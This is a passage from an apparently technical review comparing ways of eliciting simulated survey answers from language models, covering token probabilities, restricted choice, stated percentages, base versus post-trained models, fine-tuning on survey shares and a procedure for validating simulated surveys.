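The persona prompts contained strong political clues. The American voters' profiles included party and ideology, and the German ones included party identification, left-right position, and views on immigration and income differences. Hou and Wang point out that such attributes can provide much of the information needed to predict a political answer, so predicting votes from demographics alone is a different task.

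Ahnert and colleagues tested eight models, all post-trained and free to download: three from the Llama 3 family, three from OLMo 2 and two from Qwen 3. The count of ten includes the Qwen models twice because they were run with and without reasoning. Each model was given the options as full text and as letters, in the original and in reversed order. It answered once with greedy decoding and again at its default temperature, with three random seeds for the votes and one for the attitude questions. These combinations produced the 32 million answers.

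### Baselines and invalid answers

Ahnert and colleagues compared the methods with a baseline that randomly shuffles the human answers. If a share $h_k$ of people chose option $k$, the baseline's expected precision and recall for that option are both $h_k$, and so is its expected F1. Macro F1 is the average over the $K$ options, and the shares sum to one, so its expected value is $1/K$. The last column of the table gives this value.

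At the group level, they split respondents by every attribute in the profile, such as sex, state or party, and compared simulated with human shares in each group. Shuffling does not match the human shares perfectly at this level, because it gives every group roughly the shares of the whole sample. Its distance from the human shares therefore measures how much the groups differ from the average, and a method with a larger distance adds no information about the groups.

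Ahnert and colleagues counted a reply as invalid if it named none of the options. For individuals, they scored invalid replies as wrong. For groups, they dropped any run in which more than 10 per cent of replies were invalid. The two rules treat an unreliable method very differently. If a method gives a usable answer half the time in one run, and 60 per cent of those answers are right, its individual accuracy for that run is 30 per cent. The group comparison drops the run and counts only the method's runs with other models or formats that had few enough invalid replies.

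Token probabilities produced the most trouble of this kind, especially in reasoning models. The group results below therefore probably make token probabilities look better than a researcher would find them in practice.

### How to read the regressions

With so many combinations of method, model and format, Ahnert and colleagues summarise the results with a regression for each survey. For the distance between simulated and human shares, it has the form

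$$\text{TVD} = \beta_0 + \beta_{\text{method}} + \beta_{\text{model}} + \beta_{\text{format}} + \varepsilon$$

The intercept $\beta_0$ is the predicted distance for the reference case, which is first-token probabilities from Llama 8B with the options as full text. Every other coefficient is the predicted change from replacing one part of that case. Lower distances are better, so a negative coefficient is an improvement, but the sign is reversed when the outcome is macro F1 because higher scores are better.

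For the 2017 German vote, the total variation distance between the simulated and human votes is 0.476 with first-token probabilities, the reference case. It falls to 0.311 with restricted choice and 0.257 with stated percentages. To match the human votes in a typical group, almost half of the votes simulated with first-token probabilities would have to change, compared with about a quarter of those simulated with stated percentages.

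Subtracting the two coefficients puts stated percentages 0.054 ahead of restricted choice, but doesn't show whether that gap is statistically significant, because the regression tests each method only against first-token probabilities. *QSTN*, which shares two of its authors with the study, fills this gap. It analyses the same 32 million answers again with restricted choice as the reference. Adding its coefficients to its intercepts gives the predicted distances for Llama 8B with full-text options:

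| Method | US vote 2016 | German vote 2017 | German vote 2025 | US attitudes 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First token | 0.371 | 0.459 | 0.482 | 0.454 |
| First token, other tokens blocked | 0.438 | 0.532 | 0.522 | 0.498 |
| First token after "My answer is" | 0.372 | 0.359 | 0.373 | 0.421 |
| Restricted choice | 0.374 | 0.312 | 0.288 | 0.503 |
| Restricted reasoning | 0.391 | 0.277 | 0.262 | 0.419 |
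| Stated percentages | 0.300 | 0.255 | 0.275 | 0.335 |
| Free answer, then one option | 0.400 | 0.301 | 0.261 | 0.452 |
| Free answer, then percentages | 0.368 | 0.260 | 0.251 | 0.421 |

Adding another model's coefficient gives the predicted distance for that model. Qwen 32B's coefficient for the 2017 German vote is −0.108, so its predicted distance with stated percentages is 0.147.

A significant coefficient in these regressions suggests that the result would hold if somebody ran the same models on the same survey with new seeds, but it is not evidence that the result would hold on another survey. The regressions may also understate uncertainty, because *QSTN* groups the errors by random seed and decoding strategy, and the usual formulas tend to understate it when there are only a handful of groups.

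### Group shares

Stated percentages came closest to the human shares on three of the four surveys, and were significantly closer than restricted choice on each. On the fourth, the 2025 German vote, free answers turned into percentages came closest and were significantly better than restricted choice. The lead of stated percentages over restricted choice was smaller there, at 0.013, and not significant.

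The 2025 election is also the only one whose results couldn't have been in most of the models' training data. Ahnert and colleagues added it because the older results may have been. The Llama and OLMo models or their training data came out before the survey began, and the Qwen models came out shortly afterwards. If models partly reproduce published vote shares when they state percentages, their lead should shrink on a new election, as it did. One election is weak evidence for this, because the parties and the political situation had changed too.

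First-token probabilities did badly on both German votes. Starting the reply with "My answer is" closed 68 per cent of the gap to restricted choice in 2017 and 56 per cent in 2025. Much of the problem therefore came from how the reply began.

Blocking all other tokens gave worse results on every survey. This is surprising, because blocking and ordinary rescaling should give the same shares when both count the same tokens. The 10 per cent rule probably explains the difference, because it removes the plain method's bad runs but keeps those from blocking, which prevents most invalid replies. If so, the plain first-token figures in the table overstate how well that method works.

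Small groups also give stated percentages an advantage unrelated to knowledge of public opinion. The regression counts each group once, whatever its size. In a group of 20 people who split like the tap-water population, even a method that stated the true percentages would score about 0.15, because the human shares are noisy. A method that drew one answer per person from those percentages would add its own chance variation and score about 0.21.

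Total variation distance is also a poor measure of whether the simulated groups differ from one another as the surveyed groups do. Ahnert and colleagues check this with the distance correlation, which is high when groups that resemble each other in the survey also resemble each other in the simulation. For Llama 8B on the German vote of 2017, restricted choice had a correlation of 0.85 and the fixed opening had 0.59, although their total variation distances differed by only 0.026. Stated percentages had about the same correlation as restricted choice in 2017 but a lower one in 2025, at 0.87 against 0.93. A researcher who wants to compare groups therefore has less reason to prefer stated percentages than one who wants the shares.

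### The two American surveys

The method made a difference on the American vote survey. In the regressions of Ahnert and colleagues, open-ended classification fitted the group shares significantly worse than first-token probabilities, and no method fitted them significantly better. In the table from *QSTN*, however, stated percentages are ahead of both first-token probabilities and restricted choice by about 0.07, and the paper's test finds the lead over restricted choice significant. These results can both hold if first-token scores vary so much that a difference of 0.07 could be chance. Stated percentages also did better on Jensen–Shannon divergence for Llama 8B, with 0.128 compared with 0.179 for first-token probabilities and 0.199 for restricted choice.

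First-token probabilities may have done better here because of the prompt. The American profile ends with "In the 2016 presidential election, I voted for", so a candidate's name is the natural next word. The German one ends by asking whether the person voted and, if so, for which party, and a reply could easily begin with "I" or "Yes". Ahnert and colleagues also wrote the German instructions for the token-probability methods partly in English. After two German sentences, the prompt ends with "You only respond with the most probable answer option." The instructions for restricted choice are entirely in German. This mixture of languages could partly explain the poor German results, but the study has no German run of the token-probability methods without it.

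On the attitude questions, Ahnert and colleagues found only small differences between methods. They used the Wasserstein distance because the options form a scale. In a version of the analysis that covers only Llama 8B, restricted choice scored 0.070 and every other method was within 0.008 of it. But *QSTN* applies total variation distance to the same answers and finds that stated percentages beat restricted choice by 0.168, the largest lead on any survey.

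The tap-water question shows how this can happen. Suppose single answers give shares of 60, 0, 40 and 0 per cent, and stated percentages give 65, 20, 10 and 5. Against the human shares of 45, 30, 15 and 10, the total variation distance falls from 0.40 to 0.20 because stated percentages fill in the options that single answers leave empty. The Wasserstein distance falls only from 0.40 to 0.35 steps, because the misplaced single answers were only one step off. The improvement therefore matters much more for estimating how many people hold each view than for estimating the average position on the scale.

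### Individual answers

Restricted choice had the best macro F1 on three surveys, and restricted reasoning had the best on the fourth. Stated percentages were at a disadvantage in this test because Ahnert and colleagues kept only the option with the highest percentage for each person.

These results average over all the models, and a single model can behave differently. When Llama 8B was analyzed separately, stated percentages predicted individual German votes in 2017 better than restricted choice did, with a macro F1 of 0.32 against 0.27. First-token probabilities scored at most 0.15, barely above shuffled answers. On the American vote, the method made little difference for the same model, which scored between 0.45 and 0.47 with seven of the eight methods and slightly lower with the fixed opening.

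When Llama 8B saw the options as full text, none of the eight methods reached the shuffled baseline on the attitude questions. That baseline, which assigns each person another respondent's answer, scored about 0.20, while the best method, restricted reasoning, scored 0.13. A method can therefore be significantly better than first-token probabilities, in the statistical sense, and still be worse than the shuffled baseline.

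Some people are practically impossible to predict from their profiles. Ahnert and colleagues trained a conventional statistical model on the American data, and the voters it got most wrong included a strong Democrat from California who had voted for Donald Trump and an extremely conservative strong Republican from Texas who had voted for Hillary Clinton. A language model that predicted the opposite votes would be marked wrong, even though its guesses were sensible.

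Scoring the full percentages is fairer in such cases. The Brier score averages the squared differences between the probability given to each option and the outcome, which is 1 for the option the person chose and 0 for the others. A method that gives the Texan's vote a 5 per cent chance is penalised less than one that rules it out. Among the methods that produce a distribution for each person, stated percentages had the best Brier scores, while token probabilities were poorly calibrated for most models.

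### Robustness to the option format

A simulated respondent should not change its vote because the list of candidates runs in the other direction. Ahnert and colleagues measured how well the answers from the four formats agreed with Fleiss's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

$P_o$ is how often two formats give the same answer for the same person, and $P_e$ is how often they would do so if the answers were assigned at random. With the tap-water shares, $P_e$ is 0.325. A kappa of 0.74 would mean that two formats agree 82 per cent of the time, and a kappa of 0.27 would mean that they agree 51 per cent of the time.

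| Method | Models of 32–70 billion parameters | 7–8 billion | 1–3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free answer, then one option | 0.76 | 0.54 | 0.20 |
| Restricted choice | 0.74 | 0.49 | 0.18 |
| Free answer, then percentages | 0.69 | 0.45 | 0.14 |
| Restricted reasoning | 0.69 | 0.48 | 0.15 |
| Stated percentages | 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.07 |
| First token, other tokens blocked | 0.53 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| First token after "My answer is" | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.11 |
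| First token | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.34 |

In the largest models, open-ended classification and restricted choice were the steadiest methods. Plain first-token probabilities were the least steady, though those read after the fixed opening were only slightly steadier. Most methods improve with model size, but plain first-token probabilities don't. In the smallest models, all the methods were so unsteady that the choice between them hardly matters.

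No single answer format is reliable for the first-token method, because the same change can lower scores on one set of questions and raise them on another. When letters replaced the candidates' names, Llama 8B's macro F1 on the American vote dropped from 0.45 to 0.17, about half the score of shuffled answers. On the attitude questions, switching to letters nearly doubled its score, from 0.10 to 0.19.

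Kappa penalises stated percentages more than single answers because a small shift in the percentages can change the top option. For example, a model might give Clinton 48 per cent and Trump 47 in one format, and the reverse in another. Very high agreement isn't ideal either, as Ahnert and colleagues note. Profiles contain limited information, and a model that returns the same vote every time may be overconfident.

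### Reasoning before answering

The first of the study's two tests of reasoning compares restricted reasoning with restricted choice. In *QSTN*, having the model write out its reasoning brought group shares significantly closer to the human shares on the 2017 German vote (by 0.035) and on the American attitudes (by 0.084). There was no significant difference on the other two surveys.

The second turns on the built-in reasoning of the two Qwen models. The next table shows the resulting change in total variation distance across all the methods, calculated from the coefficients in *QSTN*. Negative numbers are improvements.

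| Model | US vote 2016 | German vote 2017 | German vote 2025 | US attitudes 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | −0.028 | −0.018 | +0.040 | −0.056 |
| Qwen 3 32B | +0.020 | +0.041 | +0.080 | −0.070 |

Reasoning helped both models on the attitude questions and hurt both on the 2025 German vote. The larger model did worse with reasoning on all three votes. One possible reason, which the study doesn't test, is that a profile with a party and an ideology already points to a vote, so further reasoning only makes the model more certain of it, while the attitude questions leave more to work out.

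Built-in reasoning especially hurt results from first-token probabilities, even though Ahnert and colleagues read the probabilities after the reasoning had ended. With this method, reasoning lowered Qwen 3 8B's macro F1 on the American vote from 0.46 to 0.16. The score counts invalid replies as wrong, and reasoning models produced many of them.

Two other studies also found that reasoning does not reliably improve results. *An Analysis of Large Language Models for Simulating User Responses in Surveys* (2025) found no significant difference in accuracy between direct answers and step-by-step reasoning. The reasoned answers were heavily concentrated on a few options, most of all in Llama 4. *Beyond Averages* (2026) simulated a survey about purchases and found that the simulated answers matched people's answers steadily less well as the prompts asked for more explicit reasoning. The proposed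 explanation is that reasoning commits a model to a single justification, which narrows the range of answers.

Libovický's advice to let models reason first comes from a study with a different design. He used no personas and ran one prompt many times, so the model's reasoning could vary between runs and lead to different answers. When each simulated person has a detailed profile and answers once, much of the variety has to come from the profiles, and reasoning adds less of it.

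### Computing cost

Open-ended answers, large models and reasoning models all took orders of magnitude more computing time per answer than token probabilities or restricted choice did. The experiments on the four surveys ran for 614 hours in total on two Nvidia H100 graphics processors. This averages about 0.07 seconds per simulated answer, but the time varied widely because answers ranged from a single letter to a page of reasoning.

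Any of these methods is affordable for a few hundred respondents and one question. Cost matters more when a study repeats every question across several models, formats and seeds, as a careful study should, because a cheaper method allows more of these checks. Open-ended classification was about as steady as restricted choice in large models and no better on most of the other scores, so its extra cost is hard to justify in a closed-ended survey unless the researcher wants the model's written answers.

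Asking several questions in one prompt can save more time than changing the method. In a separate experiment, *QSTN* had models rate 16 social groups from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm) on behalf of 7,530 Americans. With Llama 3.3 70B, asking for all 16 ratings at once took 1 hour 35 minutes, compared with 3 hours 22 minutes for separate prompts, and improved the fit to group answers by about 8 per cent. Some smaller models, including the smallest Gemma model, did worse with the combined prompt, so it needs to be tested on the model being used.

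### How far the recommendations reach

Ahnert and colleagues recommend justifying the choice of method, avoiding token probabilities, and considering restricted generation first for closed questions. The results support the first recommendation without much qualification. On the 2017 German vote, changing the method moved the predicted distance by up to 0.277 in *QSTN*, while changing the model moved it by at most 0.217.

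The advice against token probabilities is sound for the setup the study tested, in which the prompt tells a post-trained model to reply with the most probable option. But that instruction makes the probabilities less likely to match the share of people who choose each option. A model that followed it perfectly would put all its probability on one option for each person, even if it could predict that 45 per cent of such people would choose something else. Restricted choice has the same problem, but stated percentages don't, because their prompt asks for a probability for every option. The study therefore compares combinations of a prompt and a way of reading the answer, and doesn't show how token probabilities would perform with a prompt written for them. It also didn't test base models.

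"Restricted generation" covers two methods with different strengths. Restricted choice is the better default for individual answers, and stated percentages are better for the shares within groups. Hou and Wang caution against merging the studies by Ahnert and colleagues and Meister and colleagues into one ranking, because they compare different things. Meister and colleagues asked for a whole group's percentages, while Ahnert and colleagues asked for one person's at a time and averaged the results. Stated percentages still did well in both designs, which is encouraging because neither result depends on the other study's way of asking.

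The regressions without interaction terms assume that a method helps or harms every model by the same amount. For Llama 8B on the 2025 German vote, the estimated distance with first-token probabilities is 0.48 without interactions and about 0.85 with them. *QSTN* reasonably leaves the interactions out because so many overlapping terms make the estimates unstable, but the resulting average ranking is a poor guide to any one model. A researcher who has some human data should test two or three methods on the chosen model before settling on one.

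All the questions were about politics in two rich democracies, and three of the four surveys asked about votes. Because the American surveys were in English and the German ones in German, the study can't separate the effect of language from that of the political system, as its authors acknowledge. A vote is also unusually easy to predict when the profile includes a party. The profile gives no such clue to answers about health, shopping or trust in neighbours, and the poor scores on the attitude questions suggest that whether any method works on those topics could matter more than which one works best.

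The models had at most 70 billion parameters, and none was a commercial model of the kind many researchers use. In the pilot by Lee and colleagues, however, averaged percentages also beat counted single choices with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a commercial model. Lee and colleagues suspect that their profiles widened the gap, because each specified only one attribute, such as sex, which gave the model little basis for varying the simulated people's answers.

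## How the kind of model changes which method works

Most of the evidence against token probabilities comes from post-trained models. The ranking of the methods changes for base models and for models trained on human answers.

### Why post-training narrows the answers

Pretraining penalises a model for giving a low probability to text that people wrote. If people give answer $k$ with share $H(k)$ in the training text, and the model gives it probability $M(k)$, training reduces the Kullback–Leibler divergence

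$$D(H\,\|\,M) = \sum_k H(k)\log\frac{H(k)}{M(k)}$$

The training loss is infinite if the model assigns zero probability to an answer that some people give, so the model has to give rare answers some probability. If the training text contained the tap-water answers in their true proportions, the best possible model would give them probabilities of 45, 30, 15 and 10 per cent.

Preference training instead rewards the replies that raters like, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. If $M_0(k)$ is the probability before this training, $r(k)$ the reward and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty, the ideal result is

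$$M(k) = \frac{M_0(k)\,e^{r(k)/\beta}}{\sum_j M_0(j)\,e^{r(j)/\beta}}$$

Suppose raters prefer answer A, so that $r/\beta$ is 2 for A and 0 for the other answers. The model's probability for A then rises from 45 to 86 per cent, even though the townspeople's opinions about the water haven't changed.

Hu and colleagues add that this kind of training minimises the divergence in the opposite direction, with the model's probabilities in front of the logarithm. Leaving out an answer then adds little to the divergence. For a model that always answered A, the divergence from the human shares would be infinite in the first direction but only 0.80 in the second. Training can therefore settle on one well-rewarded answer and drop the rest.

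All of this reduces the variety of a model's replies, which directly narrows the spread of its sampled answers and token probabilities. A model that states percentages can still describe a town with mixed views, even if it writes "50, 30, 15 and 5" every time.

### Emulation and estimation

In August 2026, Grief-Albert and colleagues compared the base and post-trained versions of Qwen3-14B, Olmo 3 7B and Olmo 3 32B. They use "emulation" for having a model give many single answers, which the researcher adds up, and "estimation" for having it predict the whole distribution of answers directly.

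The test used 59 four-option questions about economic issues from a 2019 Pew poll. The models simulated the American public as a whole and six groups: Democrats, Republicans, very liberal people, very conservative people, upper-income people, and Protestants.

Emulation was a form of open-ended classification. Each model answered every question 100 times in its own words without seeing the options, and a language model then matched each answer to an option. For estimation, the models saw the options. The post-trained models stated percentages once, with greedy decoding, while the base models completed a partly written distribution several times and the researchers averaged the results.

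The table shows the average distances from the human shares over the seven conditions.

| Model | Emulation, total variation | Estimation, total variation | Emulation, Wasserstein | Estimation, Wasserstein |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, base | 0.263 | 0.236 | 0.457 | 0.492 |
| Qwen3-14B, post-trained | 0.458 | 0.213 | 0.703 | 0.422 |
| Olmo 3 7B, base | 0.248 | 0.278 | 0.415 | 0.605 |
| Olmo 3 7B, post-trained | 0.372 | 0.285 | 0.573 | 0.603 |
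| Olmo 3 32B, base | 0.274 | 0.223 | 0.443 | 0.460 |
| Olmo 3 32B, post-trained | 0.427 | 0.185 | 0.643 | 0.347 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | – | 0.142 | – | 0.267 |
| Equal shares | 0.271 | 0.271 | 0.582 | 0.582 |

The base model was a better emulator than its post-trained counterpart in every pair and every condition. Post-training improved estimation for the two larger models and made almost no difference for the smallest. Anyone who needs only the shares would do best with a large post-trained model that states percentages. Claude Opus 4.6 had about half the error of a guess that gives every answer an equal share.

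Base models were better emulators than post-trained ones, but the post-trained ones were poor. On total variation distance, base models did better than giving every answer an equal share in only 11 of 21 comparisons. All three beat this baseline for Democrats and very liberal people, whose answers were the least evenly spread, and none beat it for Republicans or very conservative people. The largest base model was slightly worse than the baseline on average. On Wasserstein distance, base models did better than the baseline in 20 of the 21 comparisons, because their misplaced answers tended to be close to the right ones.

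Sampling noise explains only a little of this. On average, between 79 and 87 per cent of the base models' answers were usable, which leaves roughly 80 per question. With that many answers, even a perfect emulator would differ from the human shares by about 0.07 on a question like the tap-water one. If the errors are independent, removing this noise would lower the Qwen base model's figure only from 0.263 to about 0.25. Grief-Albert and colleagues do not report the usable share for post-trained models, so readers can't tell whether dropping unusable answers affected base and post-trained models equally.

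The classifier is a larger source of uncertainty. It agreed with a member of the research team on 74 per cent of 200 answers, a kappa of 0.66. When both chose one of the options, they agreed 81 per cent of the time. An error rate of 19 per cent could in theory change the shares by 0.19, about the size of the emulation gap between the two Qwen models. But errors could explain the whole gap only if they moved the post-trained model's shares away from the human shares and did not affect the base model's.

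A check with first-token probabilities, which need no classifier, makes that unlikely. The base model had the lower Wasserstein distance at every Qwen3 size tested, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. In this check, the 14-billion base model did little better than giving every answer an equal share, possibly because it favoured certain letter positions. That was one reason the researchers used free text for the main test.

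The wording of the replies narrows too. Grief-Albert and colleagues measured the overlap in two-word sequences between pairs of answers to the same question, and found it 8 to 14 times higher in post-trained models. The overlap was this high even though they had sampled those models at a temperature of 1.5 to encourage variety.

### Differences between groups

A simulation should also reproduce how much groups disagree. Grief-Albert and colleagues calculated the distance between the two groups' answers for each of the 15 pairs of groups, and compared the human distances with the simulated ones.

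| Model | Correlation with human distances, base | Correlation, post-trained | Size relative to human distances, base | Relative size, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.75 | 0.54 | 0.69 | 2.24 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.68 | 0.35 | 0.66 | 2.01 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.70 | 2.06 |

If the real answers of two groups are 0.20 apart, a base model would typically put them about 0.14 apart and a post-trained model about 0.40. The post-trained models' exaggeration matches what Chen and colleagues found in commercial models. Base models were also better at showing which groups are close to each other, although the two 32-billion-parameter models hardly differed on this.

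The compression in base models is probably stronger than these figures suggest. Two sets of 80 answers drawn from the same tap-water population would be about 0.10 apart by chance, and this noise adds to the measured distance between groups. This noise matters less for post-trained models, because their answers vary so little.

Grief-Albert and colleagues suggest that a post-trained model plays a single character, the helpful assistant, who then plays the Democrat or the Protestant. Filtering every answer through one character would remove variety and could encourage stereotypes. A simpler possibility is that post-training generally concentrates the model's probabilities on fewer answers, with no character involved. Their experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

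It also covers only one topic, and the models' training text runs several years past the 2019 poll, so some of the error may reflect real changes in opinion. Companies rarely release the base versions of their strongest models, so outside researchers usually can't check whether the trade-off holds for those models.

### Questions on which people agree or disagree

Post-training does less harm on questions where people largely agree, because a narrow distribution of answers is close to the human one. Hu and colleagues measured this in *SimBench* with 13 pairs of base and post-trained models, grouping the questions by the normalised entropy of the human answers (1 for an even split).

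On the questions where people agreed most, post-trained models scored up to 40 points higher than base models on *SimBench*, where 0 is the score for predicting equal shares for every answer and 100 is a perfect match. This advantage shrank steadily as disagreement grew, with a correlation of −0.94. It disappeared at an entropy of about 0.8, and above that the base models did better. The tap-water question is above that point, with an entropy of 0.89, while a question that splits 80, 14, 3 and 3 per cent has an entropy of 0.48. Because the correlation describes averages over many questions, it is weak evidence about any single one.

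Size matters as well. The table gives the overall scores for two families of models.

| Model | Base, token probabilities | Post-trained, stated percentages |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 8.8 | −12.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 8.8 | 6.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 11.9 | 20.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 13.3 | 27.6 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 2.6 | −21.4 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 13.8 | 9.6 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 15.9 | 18.3 |

In both model families, base models did better than post-trained ones below around 14 billion parameters, and post-trained models did better above that size. A researcher limited to a small model therefore has a good reason to try a base model.

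As the column headings show, Hu and colleagues changed the elicitation method along with the model, so their results can't isolate the effect of post-training. When they read token probabilities from post-trained models instead, many of those models scored far below zero.

The same problem affects their explanation of the gain. They used a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect runs through an intermediate variable, and found that narrower answers lowered post-trained models' performance by 1.74 points while everything else raised it by 6.46. They attribute the gain to better instruction following, but it also includes any effect of switching to stated percentages.

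Asking models for percentages doesn't remove every effect of post-training. On tests of Machiavellianism and belief in conspiracy theories, even the best models often did worse than giving every answer an equal share, perhaps because their training discourages such views. Reasoning before the answer made little difference, much as in the eight-method comparison. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score fell from 40.8 to 39.5 with reasoning, while OpenAI's o4-mini rose from 27.8 to 29.0 with more reasoning.

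### Models trained on human behaviour

Some researchers train models further on records of what people chose in experiments and surveys. *BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) compared four such models with 13 general-purpose ones on nine tasks, three based on economic games and six on a 50-item personality test. In the sampled version, a model answered for one person at a time and the researchers pooled the answers. In the stated version, it described the whole population's distribution of answers in one reply.

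The table shows Wasserstein distances for three of the tasks, on a scale of 0 to 100 for the games and in steps on a five-point scale for the test items.

| Model | First move in a game, sampled | First move, stated | Test item from demographics, sampled | From demographics, stated | Test item from 49 other answers, sampled | From 49 other answers, stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 26.7 | 8.9 | 0.73 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
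| GPT-5.6 Sol | 24.9 | 6.5 | 0.88 | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21.3 | 5.4 | 0.75 | 0.41 | 0.36 | 0.44 |
| Centaur-70B | 16.9 | 32.3 | 0.43 | 0.78 | 0.49 | 0.87 |
| Socrates-Qwen-14B | 20.0 | 10.2 | 1.01 | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.57 |

Most general-purpose models did better when they stated the distribution. But when the prompt included a person's 49 other answers, sampling worked better for 12 of the 13 general-purpose models (last two columns). The variety in the profiles evidently made up for the lack of variety in the model's replies. A single question about the population can't use individual profiles, so researchers with detailed data on each person have less reason to ask for percentages.

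Centaur, a Llama model trained on psychology experiments, showed the opposite pattern from the general-purpose models. It had the second-best average rank when sampled and the worst when it stated distributions. Its training consisted of individual choices, which probably gave it little practice at describing populations.

*BehaviorBench* concludes that models trained on behaviour generally do better when sampled, but its tables clearly support this only for Centaur, which did better when sampled on all nine tasks. For the other three models, sampling did better in 13 of 27 comparisons, or about half. Training on human behaviour therefore doesn't guarantee that sampling will work better, so researchers should test both methods on the model they are using.

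Centaur also shows a trade-off between keeping the variety of human answers and predicting individual answers accurately. The standard deviation of its sampled answers was 93 per cent of the human one, compared with 53 to 70 per cent for six leading general-purpose models. But it correctly predicted answers to individual test items from demographics only 24.7 per cent of the time, against 32.4 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, and ranked 18th of 20 models on individual predictions overall.

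### Training token probabilities to match survey shares

Researchers can also train a model's first-token probabilities to predict public opinion directly. In *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025) trained models on 3,229 Pew questions and the answers of 22 American groups. For each question and group, the training reduced the divergence $D(H\,\|\,M)$ between the group's real answer shares and the model's probabilities for the option letters, the same quantity that pretraining reduces.

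They tested the models on about 500 other Pew questions and on 133 questions from the General Social Survey, which a different organisation runs. The table gives the Wasserstein distances before training, with a question-and-answer prompt, and after training.

| Model | Pew, before | Pew, after | General Social Survey, before | General Social Survey, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, base | 0.173 | 0.106 | 0.206 | 0.121 |
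| Llama 2 7B, post-trained | 0.308 | 0.109 | 0.383 | 0.148 |
| Llama 3 70B, base | 0.138 | 0.094 | 0.160 | 0.096 |
| Equal shares | 0.178 | – | 0.208 | – |

Before further training, the post-trained Llama 2 did much worse than giving every answer an equal share, because it put most of its probability on one letter. After training, it almost matched the base version on the Pew questions but was still behind on the other survey. Its poor first result therefore doesn't show that token probabilities can't carry the information. Resampling the human respondents gives a distance of about 0.03, so even the best of the trained models still had a good deal of error.

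The training also helped with groups that were not in the training data. For four such groups, defined by age, it closed an average of 45 per cent of the gap between the untrained model's error and the human sampling error, compared with 47 per cent for the groups in the training data. The trained model also adjusted its answers to the education level named in the prompt, while the untrained Llama 2 7B did not. Base models therefore look less responsive to groups here than in the study by Grief-Albert and colleagues, which used newer models and free-text answers.

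The training target makes a large difference. When Suh and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter base model only on each group's most common answer, the distance on the Pew questions was 0.163, barely better than with no training. Training it on the share of each group that chose each answer reduced the distance to 0.106.

Cao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations*, used the same approach for countries in the World Values Survey. Their score is 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon divergence, so higher is better. Before training on survey shares, Llama 3 8B scored 0.765 as a base model and 0.613 after ordinary post-training. Training on survey shares raised the base model's score to 0.812 and the post-trained model's to 0.823, slightly above the base model's.

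The post-trained Llama did better on familiar questions in new countries, where it scored 0.88 to 0.89, than on new questions, where it scored about 0.78. On a separate Pew survey, its score rose from about 0.61 to 0.76.

When Cao and colleagues put the wrong country in the prompt, the trained Llama still averaged 0.786, so most of its gain came from learning what survey answers usually look like rather than how particular countries answer. As with the other models, its answers differed less between countries than people's did. Changing the order of the options removed about an eighth of the gain on new questions and up to a third on familiar ones, so trained models still need the order checks described earlier.

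Given these studies, the advice against using token probabilities doesn't apply to every model. The method is a poor choice for an ordinary post-trained model, a reasonable one for a base model, and the natural one for a model trained to match its answer-letter probabilities to the shares of survey respondents who chose each answer. Such training requires access to the model and human answers to similar questions, which a researcher starting from scratch won't have.

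Training on one question at a time also leaves out the links between a person's answers. Huang, Li and Shao (2026), in *Simulating Respondents, Not Single Questions*, measured these links with Cronbach's alpha, which rises towards 1 as people answer related questions more consistently. On questions about human values from the European Social Survey, single-question training reduced the average divergence between Qwen3.5-9B's answer shares and the human ones from 0.075 to 0.024. But its alpha values still differed from the human ones by 0.363 on average.

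They therefore trained a second model whose input included each person's earlier answers, and used it to generate complete questionnaires. They then weighted the questionnaires so that the shares matched the first model's predictions. This reduced the error in alpha to 0.078 without making the shares less accurate. In a smaller test with only 1,000 people's questionnaires for training, the error in alpha was 0.066, but the divergence from the human shares was 0.054.

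## Checking and reporting a simulated survey

No elicitation method has done best on every survey, model and target, so each simulated survey needs its own evidence that it works. The table gives a procedure for collecting this evidence. Researchers should complete the first step and divide up their human data before they look at any simulated answers.

| Step | What it detects or prevents |
|---|---|
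| Fix the target, the score and the largest acceptable error | A score picked afterwards because it looks good |
| Choose the method on one part of the human data and test it on another | Settings that fit one sample by luck |
| Run a second elicitation method | Results that come from the method, such as options that nobody picks |
| Vary the order and labels of the options | A preference for a position or a letter |
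| Count invalid answers and refusals | Results that rest on an unusual subset of replies |
| Compare with simple baselines | Accuracy that needs no personas, or no language model |
| Report every setting, and rerun the survey later | Results that nobody can reproduce |

### Fixing the target and the acceptable error

The target has to come first because a change that helps with one target can hurt another. In *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations*, Huang and Lee (2026) had three commercial models predict how 340 respondents to the 2022 General Social Survey had answered two questions about vaccines. The profiles gave age, sex, education, income, religion and party. Some prompts described the person casually in sentences, and others used a formal survey record with a list of fields.

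On a question about confidence in the federal government's oversight of vaccine safety, Claude Sonnet 4.6 agreed better with individual respondents when given the formal prompt, but its answer shares moved 0.038 steps further from the human shares. The shares of GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3 Flash moved closer, by 0.074 and 0.088 steps. A researcher who checked only individual agreement would have adopted the formal prompt for all three models.

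The measure of agreement was a weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses. If $y$ is the real answer and $\hat{y}$ the simulated one, it equals

$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{E[(y-\hat{y})^2]}{\mathrm{Var}(y)+\mathrm{Var}(\hat{y})+(E[y]-E[\hat{y}])^2}$$

Kappa can rise while the errors stay the same or get worse, because its formula divides the squared error by a term that grows when the simulated answers are more spread out. In the main experiment, kappa was higher in 23 of 24 comparisons between prompts, but in 8 of those 23 the squared error had also risen. Reporting a plain error measure next to kappa is safer.

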